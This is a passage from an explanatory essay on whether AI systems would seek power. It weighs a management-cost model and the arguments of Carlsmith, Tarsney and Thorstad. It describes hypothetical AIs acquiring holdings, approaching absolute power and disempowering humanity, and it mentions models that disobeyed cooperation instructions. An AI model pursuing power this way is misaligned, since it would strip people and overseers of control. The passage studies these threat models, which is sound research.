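| 0.5 | No limit | 300 |
| 0.05 | No limit | 530 |

For the easily satisfied AI, each tenfold fall in management costs adds only about 230 units to its holdings. It might want some extra holdings to make success more certain, but each addition would reduce the risk of failure by less than the one before. How much an AI holds can therefore depend much more on what it wants than on how well it manages.

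### Do management costs make AI less likely to seek power?

Tarsney quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who wrote that power "is extremely useful to accomplishing objectives—indeed, it is so almost by definition". Carlsmith concluded that an AI with harmful objectives would generally have an incentive to gain power and keep it.

Management costs don't refute this, but they make it harder to say which holdings count as power. An AI loses no options by owning an extra warehouse that it can leave empty at no cost, but it may be less able to get what it wants if the warehouse takes attention away from more important things.

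Tarsney reaches a more limited conclusion than Carlsmith. Tarsney finds some truth in the idea that power helps with most goals, but shows that we often can't say which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what it wants. This probably applies to an AI choosing between a shipping line and a laboratory. The idea is more useful for predicting behavior when an agent has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, because it could then bring about almost any outcome it preferred. An owner that couldn't keep track of its holdings wouldn't have absolute power, but it might come close if it could step in wherever something threatened it, which would take far less attention than running everything.

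By contrast, Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that agents will therefore pursue it by any means. Money would help him with many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He argues that anyone predicting a catastrophe has to show that AI systems would want power so much, and care so little about the consequences, that they would accept permanently disempowering humanity to get it. He thinks the leading arguments don't show this.

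Part of his evidence is that language models understand what people mean. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumors to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence about what a model would do if it had the chance, since models clearly told to cooperate or follow rules have sometimes done the opposite. But his distinction between finding power useful and being willing to do anything for it doesn't depend on that example.

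Thorstad describes one dangerous kind of AI as valuing some goal so highly that progress it could realistically make would outweigh the harm of disempowering humanity. Under the stopping rule, each unit would be worth a great deal to such an AI, so the limit would be highest for the kind of AI that most needs one. For example, if each unit were worth 1,000 instead of 10, the owner with rising supervision costs would stop at 10,000 units instead of 100.

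The restraint Thorstad describes comes from what an agent values, not from the work of managing money. If an AI stops taking property only because it can't manage any more, each improvement in how its copies work together gives it a reason to take more. Such improvements needn't affect an AI that leaves other people's property alone because it cares about them.
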